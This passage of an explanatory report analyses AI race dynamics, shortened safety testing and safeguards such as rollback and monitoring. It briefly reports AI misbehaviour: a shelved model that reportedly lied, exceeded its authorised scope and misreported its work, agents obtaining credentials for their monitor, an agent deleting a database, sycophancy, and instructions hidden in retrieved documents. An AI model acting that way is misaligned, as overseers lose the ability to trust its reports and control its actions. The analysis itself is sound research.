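| 5 | 80% | 60% |

If two teams with e = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, either can gain by cutting its level slightly. A cut of 0.01 raises its expected result by 0.008 through a better chance of winning and lowers it by 0.005 through greater risk. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. Each still has an even chance of winning, but its expected result has fallen to 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept complete safety.

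A larger μ makes the race safer, because skill then decides the winner and teams gain less by skimping on safety. Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks.

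These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of a real race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out one of the strongest assumptions, that a disaster hits all the firms equally. If a refund agent fails, the shop that released it usually loses more than its competitors do, so it has a reason for caution that the model leaves out. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records doubts that the race has a finish line, since abilities may keep improving, and that developers would ever race with no thought for safety. Companies do compete on products without a finish line, but being first is a smaller advantage when customers can switch later.

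*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a longer race with no single choice of safety level. Three laboratories develop AI from the point where it can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists. This takes 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a rule that held all three to the pace that is best for them jointly. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under the rule.

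Gan took the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a published scenario. Both numbers are therefore assumptions of the model, and its other results depend on them. The model also holds each laboratory's safety effort fixed, so it explains haste better than it explains missing safeguards. Like the simpler model, it implies that a laboratory's managers may sincerely want to slow down and still have a reason not to do it alone.

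Openness has different effects in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues let teams learn how far along their rivals are, which can encourage them to take risks. Gan considers laboratories that publish all their findings at once, so nobody can get ahead and the reason to race disappears. This is a limiting case, because real laboratories keep much of their research private.

### Shortened tests and a shelved model

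Most evidence that pressure changes what real laboratories do comes from staff who speak to reporters. On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

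City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One current tester called this reckless and thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious.

All three articles are based on the same newspaper report, so they do not corroborate one another. Shorter tests are not always worse, because automation can fit more checks into a day, but the newspaper's sources also complained of fewer resources and less thorough work, which automation alone would not explain. The report covered testing before release, not rollback or human approval. It appeared two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

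OpenAI has also held a model back under similar pressure. In September 2026 it launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more GPT-6 models within weeks. Gangwar (2026) calls this pace breakneck in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and OpenAI expected it to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

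In Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, says the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported what it had done. Both matter for human oversight, since a supervisor who reads an agent's account of its work needs that account to be true.

This is good evidence that competition does not always determine what a laboratory does, but weaker evidence that laboratories will usually resist competitive pressure. OpenAI made the decision two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when another incident would have been especially damaging. It already had a strong model on sale, and the delay was short because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company with no other product, or with a rival about to launch, would find the same choice harder.

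### The case for releasing early

Some faults appear only in real use, so a company that waits for perfect tests may learn little from the extra time. Practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) consistently reported that nothing replaces checking a model in production. They test beforehand, and some shift their data week by week to imitate changing real conditions. But invented data cannot match the scale and variety of what users send, and only live comparisons show how people respond.

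In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. The blogger paddo recounts Anthropic's explanation in *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026). The company had reduced the model's reasoning effort to make it faster, told it to be less wordy, and introduced a bug that discarded some of its reasoning. It had tested internally for several weeks and seen no decline in the evaluations it ran.

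More weeks of the same tests would probably not have helped. Anthropic instead promised a broader set of evaluations, a waiting period for risky changes, and gradual release. paddo takes the last promise as an admission that the company had shipped prompt changes without a staged rollout. If so, even a leading laboratory skipped a safeguard that large software companies use routinely when it made a kind of change that looks too small to need one.

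Delaying a release can also harm users. If a new AI refund agent pays valid claims in a minute and the old process takes a week, honest customers wait longer for their money during each extra month of testing. A company that releases nothing until it can explain every decision may also lose the income that would fund better monitoring.

All of this supports releasing early, but only to a few people, with someone watching and a way to roll back, because a company learns from real use only if it records what happens and can act on it. The payments company Stripe shows that speed and rollback can go together. According to paddo, it released its payment software 5,978 times in a year, an average of more than 16 releases a day, and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, or 18%, while keeping reliability above 99.999%. Stripe has not said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

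The case is weaker when harm is irreversible or appears too slowly for a short canary release to catch. A patient whose medical record leaks isn't helped by what the company learns from the leak. Before ordinary customers use a product that could cause either kind of harm, the company has to learn as much as it can from simulated work, shadow runs and volunteers who understand the risk.

### Rules that push the other way

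The law can make a safeguard worthwhile for the company that pays for it. Three articles of the EU's AI Act roughly correspond to interpretability, human oversight and rollback. They apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who can get credit.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 13 | The provider makes the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supplies instructions that describe its limits |
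| 14 | People can oversee the system, override it and stop it |
| 20 | A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act immediately corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it |

Article 20 does not require a provider to keep an earlier version ready. It could comply by switching the system off, which protects the public but may leave customers without a service. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so these duties would not apply to it.

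The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its rules on systems in its list of high-risk uses, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The delay would favour companies that had put off the work over those that had already paid to prepare on time.

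A large provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the earlier formula, a fine increases the company's share of the loss. The effect depends on the chance of being caught, and a regulator can more easily check that a stop button exists than that staff feel free to press it.

NIST's voluntary risk framework covers many of the same topics. It recommends that organisations explain their models, define how people will oversee them, and plan for overriding, recovering and retiring a system. NIST doesn't penalise companies that ignore the framework. But a worried engineer can cite it as a recognised standard when asking for another week, and a customer can write the framework's recommendations into a contract.

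On 29 September 2026 six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model the audits can reduce risk by improving safety work, but they do not slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from moving faster.

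An auditor can check only what the accord's safety controls cover, so a laboratory that has never practised a rollback could pass the audit unless the controls require that practice.

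## Does leaving the safeguards out raise the risk?

Requiring rollback drills makes sense only if going without them leads to harm. The argument that rushed releases are more dangerous because they lack safeguards has four premises:

1. Some faults get through testing.
2. Without the safeguard, a fault can start to do harm, go on for longer, or do damage that nobody can undo.
3. The safeguard would have worked if the organisation had had it.
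4. Deployment pressure explains why it was missing, more than ignorance or technical difficulty.

The premise about pressure can be false while the other premises are true. Customers face the same danger whether a manager cut a safeguard or nobody thought of it. The reason matters for fixing the problem, because training can correct a lack of knowledge but can't delay a launch.

### How much each kind of evidence can show

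| Rank | Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled experiment | The same 45 risky workflows with and without Cordon | Artificial conditions |
| 2 | Statistical study | Recalls of AI medical devices | The groups differ in other ways |
| 3 | Replay after the fact | OpenAI's test of its monitor on the Hugging Face break-in | Hindsight |
| 4 | Incident account | The PocketOS deletion | No count of deployments where nothing went wrong |

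This ranking applies to judging how much a safeguard reduces risk. One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure is possible.

Incidents are a poor guide to the size of the risk because nobody counts the uneventful deployments. Suppose that 16 of 20 published failures involved systems without rollback. If 80% of all systems lack rollback, those systems fail exactly as often as the others. If only 40% lack it, they fail six times as often:

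(16 / 0.4) / (4 / 0.6) = 6

Published incidents may also leave out the most common kind of harm. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most serious failures in everyday use are hard to notice, because the output looks plausible and people get used to it before they recognise a hazard. A refund agent that wrongly refuses one customer in 50, for example, probably won't make the news the way a deleted database does. Their article is a perspective piece without new data, so it does not establish how common such failures are.

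Replays are biased by hindsight. OpenAI's staff already knew about the break-in when they concluded that their monitor would have caught it. A fairer test would also replay ordinary weeks and count the false alarms, since a team that has just dismissed 30 of them may dismiss a real one too.

Statistical studies include the systems that never failed, but they can mistake the effects of rushing for the effects of a missing safeguard. A rushed team may test less and skip rollback. Its product would then do more harm than a careful team's even if rollback made no difference, and adding rollback alone would help less than the comparison suggests. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by changing only the safeguard. Experiments so far have covered single tools and approval prompts, and few companies would agree to run without rollback for a year for research.

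### Faults that get through tests

This premise has the best support. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, and Anthropic's missed weeks of decline in Claude Code. In medicine, a March 2025 review cited by Healthcare Brew (2025) found that AI programs with strong clinical data before release "frequently" do worse in varied real clinics.

Some faults appear only over time. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a system can pass tests of single exchanges and still fail in a long conversation, because an attacker can split a harmful request across several harmless-looking messages. An agent with memory can also store a false statement in one session and act on it in a later one.

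Data from two software vendors seem to conflict. CircleCI, which runs automated tests on code before release, analysed more than 22 million test runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that the success rate for teams' main code has recovered from a five-year low and that developers repair failures sooner. But Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that production incidents per code change rose by 242.7%. Both could be true if the tests miss faults that later cause incidents, but the figures do not prove this because the two vendors have different customers and measure different periods.

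### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are a rare case where researchers have counted products with no reported problems as well as those with them. In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall database for all 950 AI devices the agency had cleared (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025). Nearly all had reached the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require the manufacturer to test a device on people first.

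Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. First recalls alone follow a similar pattern, which suggests that a few devices with many recalls aren't distorting that figure. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about 41% of the first recalls in those five years came in the first year.

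Lee and colleagues then compared devices with and without clinical validation, meaning a reported test on patients or on existing patient data. After adjusting for the type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If manufacturers recalled 4% of validated devices, for example, that ratio would mean they recalled about 10% of the others.

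Clinical validation is only a proxy for the safeguards at issue here. Validation happens before release, so the study cannot show whether rollback or an attentive doctor would have reduced the harm. A recall also requires somebody to notice a fault and act on it, so a manufacturer that never monitors its device may have no recalls because it has never found the fault. The study relied on public reports of validation and left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

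A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with published studies, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes both no difference and a threefold one. The two studies do not contradict each other, but the link is less certain than the 2.8 alone would suggest.

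### AI use, speed and instability

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys technology workers about how they build and release software. Nearly 5,000 people took part in the survey for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which uses two main measures:

- Throughput covers how often a team releases, how long a finished change takes to reach production, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release.
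- Instability covers the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that a team makes only because of an incident.

In DORA's 2024 research, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. By 2025, people who used AI more reported higher throughput but still more instability. According to Google Cloud (2025), a larger volume of changes causes instability when teams lack strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback.

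DORA cautions that these comparisons between people don't prove cause and effect. The survey also covers the use of AI to write software, and most of that software may contain no AI, so the results apply more to the refund shop's programmers than to its agent.

Fast teams do not have to be less stable. Two of DORA's seven groups of respondents, making up nearly 40% of the sample, combined high throughput with low instability. Another group, with 7%, released slowly and was still unstable. DORA therefore calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth", but that goes too far as advice to a particular team. The fast, stable teams may have spent years building tests and release tools that a slow team would lack if told to double its pace next month.

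DORA found no sign that AI use reduced the harm instability does to product performance or weakened the link between instability and burnout. This finding counts against an argument that could be made for fast releases, that instability matters less now because AI helps teams fix faults quickly.

In the survey, AI use had a stronger positive link with team performance where people used rollback often, but DORA states that relying on rollback does not directly reduce instability. This is because DORA defines a release that a team has to roll back as a failure. Faster rollback does shorten recovery time, but DORA counts that under throughput.

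DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) estimates the cost of instability in a sample calculation. After adopting AI, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour.

before: 50 × 0.05 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000

after: 56 × 0.06 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000

The rise to 6% is an assumption. In this example, cutting recovery from four hours to just under three would cancel the extra $344,000. DORA expects the added instability to last only while companies learn to use AI. However, its surveys found the link in both 2024 and 2025. The 2026 report relies on the 2025 data, so it cannot show that the problem is fading.

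### Which delay does the most harm

DORA's calculation uses a single recovery time. The loss formula introduced with the refund desk separates the time to notice, decide and revert, so it can compare safeguards. Suppose a faulty version harms r = 100 people an hour and the company can undo the harm for a fifth of them, so u = 0.2. It takes 48 hours to notice the fault, 8 to decide what to do and 24 to revert:

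L = 100 × (48 + 8 + 24) × (1 − 0.2) = 6,400 people

| Safeguards | Hours to notice, decide and revert | People left harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow monitoring, slow rollback | 48 + 8 + 24 | 6,400 |
| Slow monitoring, fast rollback | 48 + 8 + 1 | 4,560 |
| Fast monitoring, slow rollback | 1 + 8 + 24 | 2,640 |
| Fast monitoring, fast rollback | 1 + 8 + 1 | 800 |

Fast rollback removes 29% of the harm when monitoring is slow and 70% when monitoring is fast. In both cases it saves 23 hours, which spares 1,840 people. The percentage is higher with fast monitoring only because there is less total harm to begin with.

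If this company can make only one improvement, it should choose monitoring, which spares 3,760 people. Once it has both monitoring and rollback, most of the remaining delay is the 8 hours spent deciding whether to stop the system. A clear rule about who may stop it could cut those 8 hours to one and the number of people affected to 240. A company whose customers complain within minutes, but whose old version takes a day to restore, should start with rollback.

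Human approval reduces r. A reviewer who checks every action and misses 10% of the harmful ones would cut the original 6,400 to 640. A reviewer who misses 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did, would leave about 5,530.

### Whether the safeguard would have worked

The company has human approval in both of those cases, yet one result is more than eight times the other. Real incidents show the same problem. Uber had a person behind the wheel during the Tempe crash, and Knight Capital made its losses worse by restoring old code. So listing a safeguard as a requirement does not guarantee much.

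The case that leaving safeguards out raises the risk is strongest for protections that work without anyone's attention. If Railway's 48-hour delay had covered the route the agent used, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion. The case is weaker for monitoring, because somebody still has to respond. OpenAI's staff, for example, investigated suspicious activity on 27 June and let the test continue. For interpretability, the auditing experiment shows that specialists can find a planted objective, but a company with a week until launch may not know what to look for.

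Companies that speed up seem to think they need these safeguards. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity as the volume of changes grew. This is evidence that its engineers considered those changes necessary, but it does not measure how much harm they avoided.

### Whether pressure explains the gaps

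In the medical device study, companies listed on the stock market made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, and the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster, and they call for further study. The difference could also arise because listed companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can discover a fault, or because they have more staff to handle recalls.

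People in the industry do describe pressure. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that "there's always pressure to move faster" and that stability "kind of comes second". A developer DORA interviewed said managers now expect more work in less time because of AI, and described a hard deadline for shipping a product. Neither account links the pressure to a particular missing safeguard.

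The causes vary across the incidents. Lack of knowledge may partly explain the PocketOS incident, since Railway concedes that its set-up process did not make narrower access tokens obvious. Uber had a technical reason to switch off Volvo's emergency braking, but it solved the problem after the crash, so difficulty was probably not the only obstacle. OpenAI already ran reasoning monitors on other work, so neither ignorance nor difficulty easily explains why it left them off its cybersecurity tests. Pressure and simple neglect are both possible explanations.

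A better test would follow one company through several releases, some with tight deadlines and some with loose ones, and count the safeguards it skipped each time. Until somebody does that, the premise that deadline pressure contributes to skipped safeguards is plausible but has less evidence than the others.

### When safeguards mislead, break or cost too much

A weak safeguard can be worse than none if people rely on it. Kasneci and Kasneci call human review that exists in form only "fictional human oversight". Green raised the same concern about government algorithms. A shop that believes its clerk checks every payment may give the refund agent a higher spending limit than it otherwise would.

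Even a good safeguard can encourage risk-taking. DORA found that shared internal platforms, which give a company's developers common tools and guardrails, were associated with a small increase in instability. DORA thinks the platforms make teams more willing to experiment. According to the loss formula, when monitoring is fast, fast rollback cuts the loss per failure from 2,640 people to 800, so failures would have to become 3.3 times as frequent to cancel the benefit. When monitoring is slow, they would only have to become 1.4 times as frequent. A company should therefore keep counting its failures after it adds a safeguard.

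Safeguards can also introduce faults. For example, Kasneci and Kasneci note that letting a model look up documents to make its answers more accurate also lets an attacker hide instructions in those documents. A monitor can also become a target, as when OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for one. These are good reasons to limit what a safeguard can access and to test it like any other software.

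The objection about cost is harder to answer in general. The Agile Admin, a blog by software practitioners, argues that some failure is financially worthwhile if it lets a company ship more, just as some companies accept an occasional cloud outage because running in several regions would cost more. DORA's sample calculation supports that view from the company's side. The $344,000 of extra downtime is small beside about $11 million of developer time saved and almost $1 million of new revenue, before the cost of introducing AI. But a company's accounts may leave out much of the harm to customers, and the $344,000 can be worth avoiding even when AI is profitable overall.

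For a single safeguard, the comparison is simpler. Suppose fast rollback costs €20,000 a year and the company has two serious failures a year. At 1,840 people spared each time, it pays for itself if the average harm per person exceeds

€20,000 / (2 × 1,840) ≈ €5.43

A wrongly refused €80 refund is well above that figure, and a clumsy product description is far below it. A company that uses AI only to draft product descriptions can reasonably do without fast rollback, though it should still save last week's prompt, which costs almost nothing.
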